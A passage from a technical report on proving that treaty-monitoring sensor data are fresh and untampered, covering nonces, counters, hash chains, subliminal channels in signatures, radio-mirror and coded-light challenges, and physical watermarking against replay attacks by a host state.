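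If the sensor signed a notice every time it restarted, the notice would arrive on Wednesday, a day too late to fit the host's story. A backup battery inside the sealed enclosure would also help by keeping the sensor counting through Tuesday.

A timestamp in each signed message would expose a replay, because readings recorded on Monday and replayed on Tuesday would carry Monday's date. Barker (2009) warns in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* that a signed time proves nothing unless the verifier can trust the clock. A host that could set the clock forward to July in March could record quiet readings with July dates and replay them in July. If the sensor takes its time from a satellite or network signal, the host may be able to imitate the signal. A free-running quartz clock avoids that risk but drifts. At 20 parts per million, a common figure for an inexpensive crystal, the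 error grows by 1.7 seconds a day and reaches about ten and a half minutes in a year.

A counter partly makes up for the clock's weakness. The false July messages would have lower numbers than the genuine ones from April, May and June, so the inspector's computer would reject them.

In a chained record, each message also contains a hash of the one before it. The inspector's computer can start from any message it already trusts and check that nobody has removed or changed anything in a long backlog. A year of 32-byte hashes, at one a minute, takes up only about 17 megabytes. But a chain shows only the order of the messages, not when they were made, so messages recorded on Monday would still form a valid chain if replayed on Tuesday.

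| Method | What it assumes | After a power cut | If the sensor's clock is wrong | After a long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | The sensor never reuses a number, and the inspector remembers the highest | A counter in ordinary memory restarts at zero; if the inspector agrees to start again too, old messages become valid | No effect | The gap shows how many messages are missing, but not when the sensor made them |
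| Clock | The host cannot set, stop or mislead it | It may restart at a factory date | Honest data look stale, or old data pass as new | Drift has grown, so the inspector has to accept a wider error |
| Chain | The inspector holds one genuine message to start from | The sensor may lose the last hash and have to begin a new chain | No effect | The backlog can be checked if the sensor kept it |
| Nonce | A two-way link and unpredictable numbers | The inspector sends a new one | No effect | A new reply proves nothing about the missing period |

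To avoid repeating counter numbers after a power cut, the sensor reserves them in blocks of a thousand and writes the end of each block to permanent memory before using any of it. When power returns, the sensor jumps to the next block, wasting any numbers left in the old one. The inspector has to expect these jumps, which are explained in the restart notice.

### One exchange, message by message

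With a nonce, the inspector does not have to trust the sensor's clock. This example builds on Barker's basic scheme. Suppose an inspector at headquarters wants a current reading from a neutron counter on the host's site. The count takes 60 seconds, and the inspector allows another 10 seconds for network delay.

1. At 14:00:00 the inspector's computer generates a random 128-bit number, N, and stores it. It then sends a request containing the sensor's identity (17), the request number (4,182), N, the instruction to count for 60 seconds, and the inspector's own signature.
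2. The sensor checks the inspector's signature and confirms that the request number is higher than the last one. Only then does it begin to count.
3. The sensor replies with its identity, the request number, N, its own message number (88,310), the start and end times by its clock, the result (24,720 counts) and a hash of message 88,309. It signs all of this together.
4. The reply arrives at 14:01:02. The inspector's computer checks that the signature is valid for sensor 17, that N matches the stored number, and that the reply came before 14:01:10. It also checks the message number, the hash and the clock times. It then marks N as used, so a second copy of the reply will fail.

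The next day the inspector sends request 4,183 with a new nonce, and the host answers with the previous day's stored reply. The signature is valid because the sensor signed that message, but the nonce is wrong, so the inspector's computer rejects it. If the host writes the new nonce into the old reply, the nonce matches but the signature fails. To pass both checks with old data, the host would need a reply that the sensor had signed with the new nonce before the inspector generated that nonce.

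A host might try to collect such replies in advance by sending the sensor nonces of its own. A 16-bit nonce has only 65,536 possible values, so at one reply a minute the host could collect replies to all of them in about 45 days. With 128-bit nonces, a host that collected a million replies a second for ten years would have about one chance in a million billion billion of holding the reply to the inspector's next nonce. Barker requires the random value to have at least as many bits as the security strength of the signature, so 128 bits is enough for a signature scheme with 128-bit security. The inspector's signature on each request also stops the host from collecting replies, as long as it does not have the inspector's key.

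Without a deadline, the host could hold the request for an hour, put the material back where it belongs, and then pass the request to the sensor. The requests also need to come at unpredictable times. If they came at noon every day, the host could return the material just before noon and remove it again afterward.

Barker points out that the message may be older than the nonce. The exchange proves that the sensor signed after it received N, but a badly designed sensor could attach N to a count it had finished an hour earlier. In the example, the sensor's software starts the count only after the request arrives, and the inspector has to trust that software.

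Chaining extends the protection to readings between requests. Every message after a nonce reply depends on that reply through the hashes, so the sensor must have made the message after the inspector issued the nonce. The next nonce reply depends on all the messages before it, so they must have existed when the sensor signed that reply. With one request an hour, the inspector can date every reading to within about an hour, even though only one reading in sixty contains a nonce.

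### Links that run one way

To use a nonce, the inspector has to send it to the sensor, and some hosts will refuse to let an outside party send signals to equipment in a sensitive building. If the sensor can only transmit, the inspector has to rely on the sensor's counter and clock and on each message's arrival time.

Drones that broadcast their identity have a similar problem, because the people receiving the broadcast cannot challenge them. IETF's *DRIP Auth Formats* (2023), a draft standard, suggests that each signed broadcast expire about two minutes after its start time, allowing for differences between clocks. A broadcast replayed within those two minutes will still pass the check. A treaty sensor whose clock may be ten minutes out by the end of the year would need a wider window. A host could also delay every message slightly longer than the one before, which would look like a slow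 clock to headquarters. The host could not alter the signed data, but if it could read them, the delay would give it time to notice an incriminating reading and stage a breakdown before the message was due.

One way to challenge a sensor without an inward link is to store a secret schedule in it. The sensor and the inspector calculate the same series of codes or measurement times from a shared secret number. The sensor might take an extra count at 03:17 and another at 11:42, and only the inspector would know to expect them. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, mentions a military version in which each message ends with a one-time code known only to the sender and the receiver. The weakness is that the sensor holds the secret behind every future code, so a host that extracts it can calculate them all, and the inspector will notice nothing. A host that can make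 the sensor's clock run fast may get the codes early without extracting the secret.

A public beacon avoids this by publishing a new random number at fixed intervals, which the sensor receives and includes in its next signed message. The number is not secret, so there is nothing to steal, and nobody can know it before publication. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar service that sends "time ticks" to many devices at once, so none of them needs its own clock. The sensor still needs a way to receive the number, but a host may object less to a public broadcast than to a private line from the inspector.

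The host may control the path the values take to the sensor. Birkholz's 2023 document warns that an attacker can drop or delay such values, which may lead a verifier to accept old evidence as current. Inspectors' own computers should therefore receive the values by a route the host cannot interfere with.

A public value proves only that the sensor signed the data after the value appeared. A host can exploit this if the sensor has no clock and stores its readings for an annual visit. On Tuesday, the host switches the sensor off, moves some material, and saves that day's public values. On Wednesday, after returning the material, the host switches the sensor on and feeds it Tuesday's values. The sensor then signs Wednesday's normal readings so that they appear to come from Tuesday, which is the reverse of an ordinary replay because new data are passed off as old.

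To rule out backdating, the inspector needs proof that the data existed by a certain time. If the inspector receives the data promptly, the time of receipt is enough. Otherwise, an outside party can timestamp the data. In Barker's scheme, the sensor includes a trusted timestamp in its message and signs it, and a timestamping authority then signs the sensor's signature together with the current time. The sensor must have signed the message between those two times. For a chained record, one timestamp on the latest hash each day would cover all of that day's messages.

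Inspectors who only need to convince themselves can use their own record of when each message arrived. If they want to convince other governments, those governments must all trust whoever supplied the timestamps. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, has proposed withdrawing Barker's document because two outside standards, ANSI X9.95 and ISO/IEC 18014, now cover timestamping more fully. Designers should follow those standards for the details, but the reasoning about "after" and "before" still holds.

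### The host's fear of hidden messages

Nonces and signatures are long numbers that look random, so a host may reasonably wonder whether they contain hidden information. This worry is nearly as old as the idea of signing treaty data. Gustavus Simmons, who worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the term "host" to systems for checking a ban on nuclear tests. The monitoring party wanted data from the host's territory that the host could not forge, while the host wanted to read everything that left, to be sure the instruments were not also sending out intelligence.

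Simmons called the early solution authentication without secrecy. The sensor adds expected digits to each message, for example 16 zeros after a 48-bit message, and encrypts the whole. If the host invents an encrypted message, the chance that it will decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is one in 65,536. If the same key encrypts and decrypts, the host could use it to forge messages, so the monitor can hand it over only after the message has been sent. Until then the host has to trust that the message contains no other information. With a public-key system, the host can have the decryption key from the start and read every message before forwarding it.

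*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States was considering in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signatures that they could verify and the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that such signatures could carry hidden messages, which he called a subliminal channel. At first the channel could hold only a couple of bits, but ten bits would be enough to identify one silo in a thousand. The protocol was never used. Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the hidden channel, according to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

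Simmons's 1985 paper shows how a larger channel works in a signature scheme invented by Taher ElGamal. Two numbers are public, a large prime *p* and a base *w*, and the signer has a secret key *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer chooses a random number *r* and calculates

*x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*.

The signer then finds the *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Because *r* can take so many values, each message has a vast number of valid signatures. To send a hidden message, the signer uses that message as *r*. To recover it, a receiver who knows *u* subtracts *ux* from *m* and divides by *y*, modulo *p* − 1. The signature looks ordinary to everyone else, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

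The receiver needs the signing key, *u*. An inspector who used this channel could therefore also forge the sensor's readings, and any third party who found out would give the sensor's evidence little weight. That might deter some inspectors, but it would not reassure a host whose main worry is espionage.

In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed that the host relay the messages and change them on the way. The sensor proves that a message is authentic by answering a series of random questions from the inspector. The host mixes its own random numbers into the answers, which destroys anything hidden in them but leaves the proof intact.

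Desmedt also saw that the inspector could hide instructions in its questions. The remedy would work for an ordinary nonce too. The host first chooses a random number and sends the inspector an encrypted copy, so that the host cannot change the number later. The inspector then sends its own random number. The host combines the two, passes the result to the sensor as the nonce, and reveals its number so that the inspector can check the result. Neither party alone chooses the nonce, so any instruction coded in the inspector's number is scrambled. Desmedt notes that information can still leak through analogue effects such as slight variations in timing. The host has to deal with those separately.

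*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) proposes joining two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. None of the data has to be kept secret. The parties can forge a message undetected only if all of them take part, and outside arbiters can check the evidence. Simmons calls this a complete technical solution and lists retransmission among the deceptions it addresses. But he assumes that a working data-acquisition system already exists and that the host can cheat only by manipulating the data. This excludes most attacks on detectors and cables, so his claim holds only for what happens after the data are signed.

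### Authentication in the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty put these ideas to use worldwide. Its International Monitoring System includes seismic stations and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. In 1996, while states were finishing the treaty, several Sandia papers discussed how to protect the data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures at all critical stations. A shared secret key would be unsuitable because many states need to check the data. More recently, Mukhortova noted in a poster comparing methods for on-site inspections that only a digital signature prevents senders from later denying that they sent a message.

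In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos called for signatures on the commands sent to stations as well as on their data. If a station obeys unsigned commands, a host can change its settings or switch it off without others knowing who did it. Draelos also recommended tamper protection for the sensors, short-term storage at each station, and sharing control of the keys among several parties, and warned that states had not agreed on a threat model, a description of who might attack the network and how. Herrington, in *Data surety demonstrations*, reported tests in which hardware authenticated both data and commands, in a new system and in equipment already in use.

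The network still depends on signatures, and people have to manage the keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a three-day course that the treaty organisation held in Vienna in April 2026 for station key operators. The operators were to learn how to generate key pairs, request certificates, and install them on particular models of digitiser. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain station, and a digitiser is the device that turns a sensor's signal into numbers.

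States nominate the station operators, so the person managing a station's keys may work for the state that the station is monitoring. The signatures protect well against tampering on the way to Vienna, but their protection against the host state depends on whether the private key ever leaves the hardware.

### Replacing keys and algorithms

An instrument may stay in place longer than its signing key should stay in use. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes how to replace the key on one make of test-ban digitiser without interrupting the record. The digitiser generates a new key pair and an identification number for it. The operator normally installs the new certificate at the receiving end before the digitiser starts signing with the new key. Each signed block of data carries the key's number, which identifies the certificate the receiver should use. A script can automate key generation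 and activation at unstaffed stations.

Replacing a key also gives the host an opportunity to substitute its own. A public key is not secret, but Birkholz's 2023 document stresses that it has to travel safely from the device to whoever certifies it, because an attacker could otherwise get its own key certified instead. The sensor can protect the transfer by signing its new public key with the old private key, unless the host has already stolen the old one. With enough time and equipment, a laboratory can sometimes extract a key from a chip, so an inspector should not assume that any key is safe forever. Inspectors would be wise to make some replacements in person and to have the sensor erase each old key so that a later thief cannot sign messages with it.

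Changing the key does not help if the signature algorithm is weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are also designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward their plans to move their own systems to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

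Inspectors with older sensors in the field cannot tell from this announcement whether their signatures are at risk. They would be prudent to plan replacements now anyway, because changing the algorithm in a treaty instrument takes longer than updating a website. Inspectors have to open the enclosure or send a signed software update, and the host will want to examine the new software before it runs.

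Signature schemes can prove weaker than cryptographers expect. Simmons's 1985 paper used two as examples, and John Pollard broke one of them within a week of Simmons's talk. Newer algorithms are not always safer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme intended for the post-quantum era, though it affected no working systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, because the move to new algorithms is still under way.

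A sensor meant to last for decades could sign every message with two algorithms based on different mathematics, and the inspector could accept only messages that pass both checks. This takes more bandwidth and computing power, but the record could still be trusted if someone found a way to break one of the algorithms. A short reply deadline helps if forging each signature takes a month of computing, but not if a month's work reveals the private key, because the host can then answer every nonce on time.

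Once a signature algorithm fails, a host can produce messages with old dates and valid signatures, and claim that the inspector's copies are the forgeries. The inspector can prevent this by having its archive timestamped again with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails. The new timestamp proves that the records existed before forging them became feasible.

Even with sound keys and algorithms, a valid reply proves only that the signing unit is live. If the host had connected Baldwin's pulse generator to the neutron counter in the example, the unit would sign the false count with the fresh nonce, reply on time and pass every check at headquarters.

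## Challenging the monitored room or scene

A host can deceive a camera without electronics by hanging a photograph of a quiet storage hall in front of the lens. The camera will then sign every picture it takes of the photograph. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues discuss this "before the lens" tampering and mention a partial remedy, placing several cameras so that each has another in view.

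A stronger remedy is to change the scene in a way the host could not have predicted and check that the readings show the effect. This works like a nonce, except that the unpredictable number changes the room as well as the message.

### Virtual proofs of reality

The general principle comes from *Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014), which considers how a host can prove a physical fact, such as an object's temperature, over a data link. The inspector makes a *witness object* and gives it to the host, in place of a sealed sensor with a secret key. The witness object contains no key, and the host may open and study it.

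In the temperature version, the witness object is a chip. Random manufacturing differences determine its output for each input, and the output also varies unpredictably with temperature. Before handing the chip over, the inspector brings it to each temperature of interest, feeds it random inputs and keeps a secret list of the outputs. Suppose the host later claims the chip is at 20°C. The inspector sends several inputs from the 20°C part of the list, and the host runs them through the chip and returns the outputs. The inspector compares these with the list, then deletes the used entries so that nobody can reuse them. For one proof a day for a year, with ten inputs per proof and ten possible temperatures, the list would need 36,500 entries.

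Correct answers show that this chip was at 20°C during the exchange, but not that the room was. A host could keep the chip in a refrigerator while the equipment beside it ran hot. Rührmair points out that the proof establishes the chip's location only if nothing except data can enter or leave the host's premises. The refrigerator trick fails if the room itself is the witness object.

### Twenty mirrors in a steel container

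Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, used a room in this way. They were thinking of nuclear warheads in storage, which make up about 70 per cent of the world's stockpile. Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves* (2023) gives the number as about 9,000. These weapons are hard to monitor, so existing arms-control agreements do not cover them. Satellites cannot see into the bunkers, and a host may refuse cameras inside.

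In this method, one antenna sends out a radio signal, which bounces off the walls and objects in the room, and another antenna receives the mixture of echoes. Moving an object changes some of the signal's paths and therefore the mixture. To stop the host from recording the echoes once and replaying them whenever the inspector asks for a reading, the apparatus includes 20 motorised aluminium mirrors. Each setting of the mirrors produces a different mixture.

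In a single visit, inspectors install the apparatus, seal the room, measure the response to many random mirror settings, and take away a list of the settings and responses. From then on they send settings from the list to the host, which must turn the mirrors, measure the response and reply within an agreed time. If the reply is close enough to the stored response, the inspectors accept it and delete the entry.

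The queries should come perhaps a minute apart, so that the host has no time to interfere with the room between them. To avoid using up the list, the inspector mixes in decoys, which are random settings that nobody measured during the visit. The host cannot tell decoys from real queries, although the inspector can check only the replies to real ones. Suppose the inspector sends one query a minute and a random tenth of them are real. A year's supply of real queries would be about 52,600 entries, which the inspectors could collect in under six hours at 0.4 seconds per measurement. If the host removed a warhead for half an hour and invented replies to the 30 queries sent in that time, there would be about a 4 per cent chance that none of them were real.

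The prototype stood in a steel container 6 metres long and a little over 2 metres wide and high, among empty 55-gallon drums. Each mirror could turn in steps of 1.8 degrees. A laboratory instrument measured the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz, where wavelengths range from 10 centimetres down to about 3.3. A response is therefore a list of 100 numbers, and the distance between two responses **a** and **b** is

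*d*(**a**, **b**) = √ Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)².

Over four weeks, repeated measurements at the same mirror setting stayed much closer together than measurements at different settings. Tobisch and colleagues set their threshold at three standard deviations above the average distance between repeats. They put one drum on a sliding table and moved it in steps of a quarter of a millimetre. A shift of about 1 millimetre crossed the threshold, and at 7.5 millimetres the response had changed as much as when they removed the drum. These are averages over 100 mirror settings, so a single query might miss a shift of 1 millimetre.

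A host that took a warhead out and brought it back would have to put it in almost exactly the same place. But this sensitivity also means nobody can use the room for anything else. If a worker moved a drum to repair a leak, the inspectors would probably have to come back and measure a new list.

The drums were empty, but full ones would have given the same result because radio waves at these frequencies do not pass through steel. The response depends on where a closed container stands, not on what it holds. Inspectors need another way to establish at the start that each container holds a warhead, and a seal to show that nobody has emptied it since.

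### Recording, copying or predicting the responses

Twenty mirrors with 200 positions each have about 10⁴⁶ settings, but a mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees before the change in the response is reliably detectable. That leaves about eight useful positions per mirror and 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, useful settings. A host could not record them all, because a year of continuous recording at 0.4 seconds a measurement would cover only about 79 million, or one in 15 billion. Tobisch and colleagues also tested looking up the recorded settings most similar to the one requested, but this did not help.

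The host could also build an identical room and take its measurements there. To make copying harder, inspectors could bring in objects with complicated random shapes, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil or bent panels of metal foam, shortly before they seal the room. Simulating the room on a computer would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, about a thousand times more unknowns than in the largest supercomputer simulations of this kind as of 2023.

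The host's most practical attack is to measure the responses to many settings and train a model to predict the rest. Of the models that Tobisch and colleagues tried, a neural network with eight hidden layers did best. With about a million examples, it could not produce acceptable replies for 16 or 20 mirrors, but its error fell steadily with more examples. Extending that trend, they estimated that about 3 million examples would break the 16-mirror version and about 11 million, which would take about eight weeks to collect, would break the 20-mirror version.

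Their test of success favoured the host, because they counted the system as broken once the average prediction error fell below the threshold. To fool the inspector every time, the host would need more accurate predictions. But they also assumed that better network designs would reduce the number of examples needed by only a constant factor, as in other areas of deep learning. A factor of ten would cut the eight weeks to less than six days. The network's only input was the mirror angles. A real host also knows the room's dimensions and the position of everything in it, and might need fewer examples if it built that knowledge into the model.

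### Who can turn the mirrors

Tobisch and colleagues designed the system to work without tamper-resistant hardware, so the inspector has to assume that the host can measure whenever the apparatus is free, not only when the inspector sends a query. One query a minute occupies the apparatus for 0.4 seconds, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the time for the host's own measurements. Filling that time with decoy queries would not help, because the host can learn from every query it answers and would still collect the 11 million examples in the same eight weeks.

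If the extrapolation is right, the prototype would protect a store for about two months after an inspector's visit. After that, the host could empty the room and send predicted responses. A short deadline would not prevent this, because a trained network produces a response in a fraction of a second.

Adding mirrors lengthens the time a host needs to learn to predict responses. Tobisch and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows as a power of the number of mirrors. Their figures for 16 and 20 mirrors imply a power of nearly six, so 40 mirrors would require roughly 600 million examples. This estimate is extrapolated from two figures that were themselves extrapolated, so only its order of magnitude is informative. Going from 20 to 40 mirrors would increase the number of possible settings far more, from 10¹⁸ to 10³⁶, but that increase would not itself slow a host that predicts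 responses.

Limiting how fast anyone can use the apparatus also gains time. For example, the mirrors could be limited to moving no more than once per minute after the inspectors have made their list.

| Mirrors | Examples needed for prediction | Time to collect them at 0.4 seconds each | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 million | 2 weeks | 6 years |
| 20 | 11 million | 8 weeks | 21 years |
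| 40 (rough estimate) | 600 million | 8 years | More than 1,000 years |

A speed limit works only if the host cannot replace the motor controller with a faster one. The inspector would have to seal the controller and check the seal, which brings back some of the trusted hardware that Tobisch and colleagues wanted to avoid. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a store that inspectors already visit every year.

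A newer device, the reconfigurable intelligent surface, can change a room's echoes without motors. It is a panel whose reflections a computer can alter electronically. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds such a panel to a radio tamper detector. This made the detector more robust against disturbances in its surroundings, and random panel settings helped the detector withstand an attacker who manipulated the radio signal. The paper suggests using random settings for remote challenges like Rührmair's, but leaves that and long-term stability to future work.

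Electronic switching would also speed up the host's measurements. If each measurement took a millisecond, 11 million would take about three hours, so a panel would need either a much more complicated response than 20 mirrors produce or a strict speed limit. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) describes a version that checks a radio transmitter's identity, in which the receiving party picks a random panel setting before each message. That party controls the panel, whereas in a treaty store the panel would stand in the host's building.

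### Clocks, lamps and coded light

Analogue cameras cannot sign their pictures, so three US national laboratories and a consulting firm built a clock that stands in the camera's view. *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development* (Weeks, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) describes how the clock's lights display the time and a code that the clock calculates from the time and a secret key. This puts an authenticated timestamp into every picture.

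The designers took the clock to an international exercise in weapons dismantlement in November 2011, where it worked poorly. They had worried that the host would film the clock with another camera and insert its display into a false scene, so they fitted narrow tubes in front of the lights. At 15 feet, all the lights were visible only within an 18-inch circle, which made the clock extremely difficult to align with its camera. The room was also so large that each light covered less than one pixel in the picture, and the software had trouble telling which lights were on. Because the host had already certified the clock, nobody could connect a computer to it, so someone had to type the 128-bit key into the inspectors' database by hand.

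Weeks and colleagues suggest mounting the clock very near the camera, which would solve most of these problems. But a host could then put a photograph just behind the clock, and the camera would record a current code in front of an old scene.

The challenge is better placed on the objects that the inspector cares about. Baldwin and colleagues proposed in 2014 to shine spots of light into the scene and vary their colour, brightness, size, number and position at random. The camera takes several pictures with different spots, and software compares them pixel by pixel. The spots can be too faint for people to notice. The work at Sandia began with places too radioactive for electronics, where mirrors would carry the image through a long pipe to a camera outside. A host has more places to insert a false image when there is a pipe. The method would also suit ordinary surveillance cameras.

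Their simple mock-up had a safeguards camera, about 2 metres of optical path, and light-emitting diodes in four colours, two of them at or beyond the edge of human vision. A blue spot on a toolbox was visible in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated the comparison, synchronised the lamp with the camera or made the spot move.

If the lamp sits beside the camera and the host hangs a photograph of the scene in front of both, the photograph will reflect the spot of light, so an inspector has to check more than whether the spot appears. A spot on a nearby sheet of paper will usually be brighter than one on a cask 10 metres away, and it will appear in a different position if the lamp and the lens are some distance apart. It also will not bend over the edge of the cask or produce a shadow of the cask on the wall behind. A lamp at the far end of the hall would be harder for the host to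 defeat, because its light would never reach the front of the photograph.

*Multi-Layered Video Authentication for Treaty Inspection Regimes* (Weber, 2022) outlines a Sandia project to insert authentication data into a remote camera's video in real time. Sandia's industrial partner on the project, Prometheus Security Group, has patents on putting encrypted light pulses into a scene, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *PSG Secures Dual Patents for Encrypted Light Scene Authentication Technology*.

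Researchers worried about faked videos have since developed similar methods for ordinary rooms. *Noise-Coded Illumination* (2025) adds a code to the light in a lecture hall. The code makes it easier to find edits to a video filmed there, including a changed slide, an object added by a generative model, and a passage cut from a speech. TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes* reports that the method kept working despite video compression, camera movement and different light levels, indoors and outdoors.

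*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (Kawachi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) describes a lamp that switches between two kinds of white light up to 15 times a second. The two look the same to people but slightly different to a camera, because a camera's colour filters do not respond to light exactly as the eye does. A 10-second video can carry 128 bits, enough for a full-length nonce.

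But the method needs two pictures for each bit, and IAEA cameras take stills. 128 bits would take more than four minutes at one picture a second, and almost two days at one every ten minutes. A treaty camera would need a change in the scene that carries more information in each picture, such as spots in varying positions.

People in the room may not notice the code, but a host with its own camera can read it. The host could then add the same code to a recording and show the result to the inspector's camera. This would be fairly easy with the two-whites lamp, because the software of Kawachi and colleagues averages the change over the whole picture, and tinting each recorded frame would produce the same average. With several lamps, each carrying its own code, the host would also have to reproduce how each one lights every surface. The inspector can make this harder by changing the light just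 before the camera takes a picture, leaving the host only a fraction of a second to calculate and display the false scene. No published test has measured how well a host with modern graphics hardware could fool a treaty camera this way.

### Sensors that stop transmitting

Radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and laser scanners send out a signal and measure what comes back. *PyCRA* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2015) proposed testing such sensors by switching the transmitter off at random moments. Reflections should then stop, so if the receiver still picks up a signal, another device is producing it. To avoid being caught, an attacker playing recorded echoes has to detect that the transmitter is off and stop the playback, and no equipment can do this instantly.

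The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, which could hide a quick attacker. In a longer paper, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), they solve this with a mathematical model of the sensor. The model predicts how the signal should fade when there is no attack. The sensor subtracts the prediction from each measurement, which leaves a remainder *z*, and calculates the average square over *T* measurements:

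*g* = (1/*T*) Σ *z*².

If *g* exceeds a threshold based on normal noise, the sensor raises an alarm. In one example, the sensor's signal took 35 milliseconds to fade and the attacker's took only 2. The attacker switched off as soon as the sensor's signal began to fall, but those 2 milliseconds were enough to trigger the alarm.

Shoukry and colleagues tested the idea on a magnetic sensor of the kind that measures wheel speed in cars. When it took 10,000 measurements a second, it reliably detected attackers who needed 500 to 700 microseconds to stop. At 30,000 a second, it could detect attackers who needed only 100 to 200 microseconds. They also restarted the transmitter at low power after each silence, so that noise would make the attacker take longer to notice it was back on. Reducing the signal's strength to a third makes that delay nine times as long. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance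 of a mistake at each silence has a better than 99 per cent chance of making at least one mistake over 500 silences.

Less than a year after the original paper, *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed how to evade the test completely. The researchers built the test into a medical drop counter and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical parts. A digital sensor measures at intervals. At 10,000 measurements a second, the gaps last 100 microseconds, and an attacker who can stop sending the false signal within a gap leaves nothing to detect. Measuring more often shortens the gaps, but the attacker can also buy faster parts.

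The method also assumes that the attacker cannot reach the sensor or alter the object it measures. An enclosure can protect the sensor, but in a treaty the object belongs to the host. Many treaty instruments, including most gamma-ray and neutron detectors, also emit no signal to switch off. Spent-fuel instruments that use an electrical neutron generator are an exception. The inspector could turn the generator off at random times and check that the count fell to the level the fuel produces by itself.

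### The price of a challenge

All these methods require the inspector to keep something secret. If the host stole the list of mirror settings, it could record the correct responses to all 52,600 real queries in about six hours and then empty the room. For methods that use light, the secret is the next pattern, so the device that chooses it needs the same protection as a signing key.

Deadlines create disputes because a host that has removed a warhead will want to blame a network fault for its late replies, and an honest host will sometimes have a real fault. The parties should agree beforehand how many late replies they will tolerate and when inspectors may visit. Otherwise the host could delay as long as it wanted by reporting faults.

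Gradual changes in the room can also make an honest host's replies fail the check. The four weeks of radio measurements were taken in a container kept indoors, whereas a bunker may go through a full year of changing temperature and humidity. The inspector could loosen the threshold, but that would also let larger movements pass. Updating the stored responses from the host's recent replies would be riskier, because a host could shift a drum by half a millimetre at a time and each reply would look like ordinary drift from the last. An inspector in the room should take any new reference measurements.

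Challenges also intrude on the host's site more than ordinary sensors do, because they put energy into it. A host would want proof that a radio transmitter is safe near explosives and that the responses do not reveal the shape of a weapon. Baldwin and colleagues chose light-emitting diodes over lasers partly because facility operators might not accept the danger to workers' eyes. Visible flicker at the low rates that cameras can record may cause discomfort or even epileptic seizures, so Kawachi and colleagues tried to make their flicker invisible.

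Radio challenges suit a sealed store, where the correct responses can stay the same for months. In a working plant, people and materials move all day, and temperatures and flows vary with production, so a list of correct responses would be useless within a month. The inspector instead needs a model that predicts how the process should respond to a small random change in its controls.

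## Adding a random signal to a controlled process

In a controlled process, a computer reads sensors and adjusts pumps, valves or heaters to keep conditions near a target. The computer often uses a model to predict each reading from earlier readings and the commands it has sent. The *residual* is the measured value minus the predicted one. In normal operation residuals are random noise of a known size, so unusually large ones suggest a fault or an attack.

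A recording can pass this test. In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli worked out when that happens and proposed a remedy, now known as a *physical watermark*: a small random change to the process whose effect must appear in live readings. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, surveys the method and its later variants.

### Why the residual test misses a replay

The theory describes the process with two equations:

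*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ + *w*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *v*ₖ

The subscript *k* numbers the readings. The state *x* lists how far each temperature, level or pressure is from its target, *u* is the command, and *y* is the sensor reading. Random disturbances *w* affect the process, and random noise *v* affects the measurement. The matrix *A* describes how the state at one reading affects the state at the next, *B* how commands change the state, and *C* how the sensors respond to the state.

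Before each reading arrives, the computer predicts the state, *x̂*ₖ. The residual is *r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *Cx̂*ₖ. The computer then corrects its prediction by adding *Kr*ₖ, where the Kalman gain *K* sets how much weight a new reading gets. It multiplies the corrected estimate by the control gain *L* to obtain the next command. Combining these steps gives the next prediction:

*x̂*ₖ₊₁ = (*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*)*x̂*ₖ + (*A* + *BL*)*Ky*ₖ

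Here *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1.

If an attacker replays last month's readings, the computer's predictions follow the same equation as last month, with the same values of *y*. Only the starting prediction is different, and at each reading that difference is multiplied by the matrix (*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*). If this matrix is stable, repeated multiplication shrinks the difference toward zero. The computer soon makes nearly the same predictions as last month and gets nearly the same residuals, which looked normal then. The alarm rate falls to the false-alarm rate, the rate at which noise alone triggers alarms.

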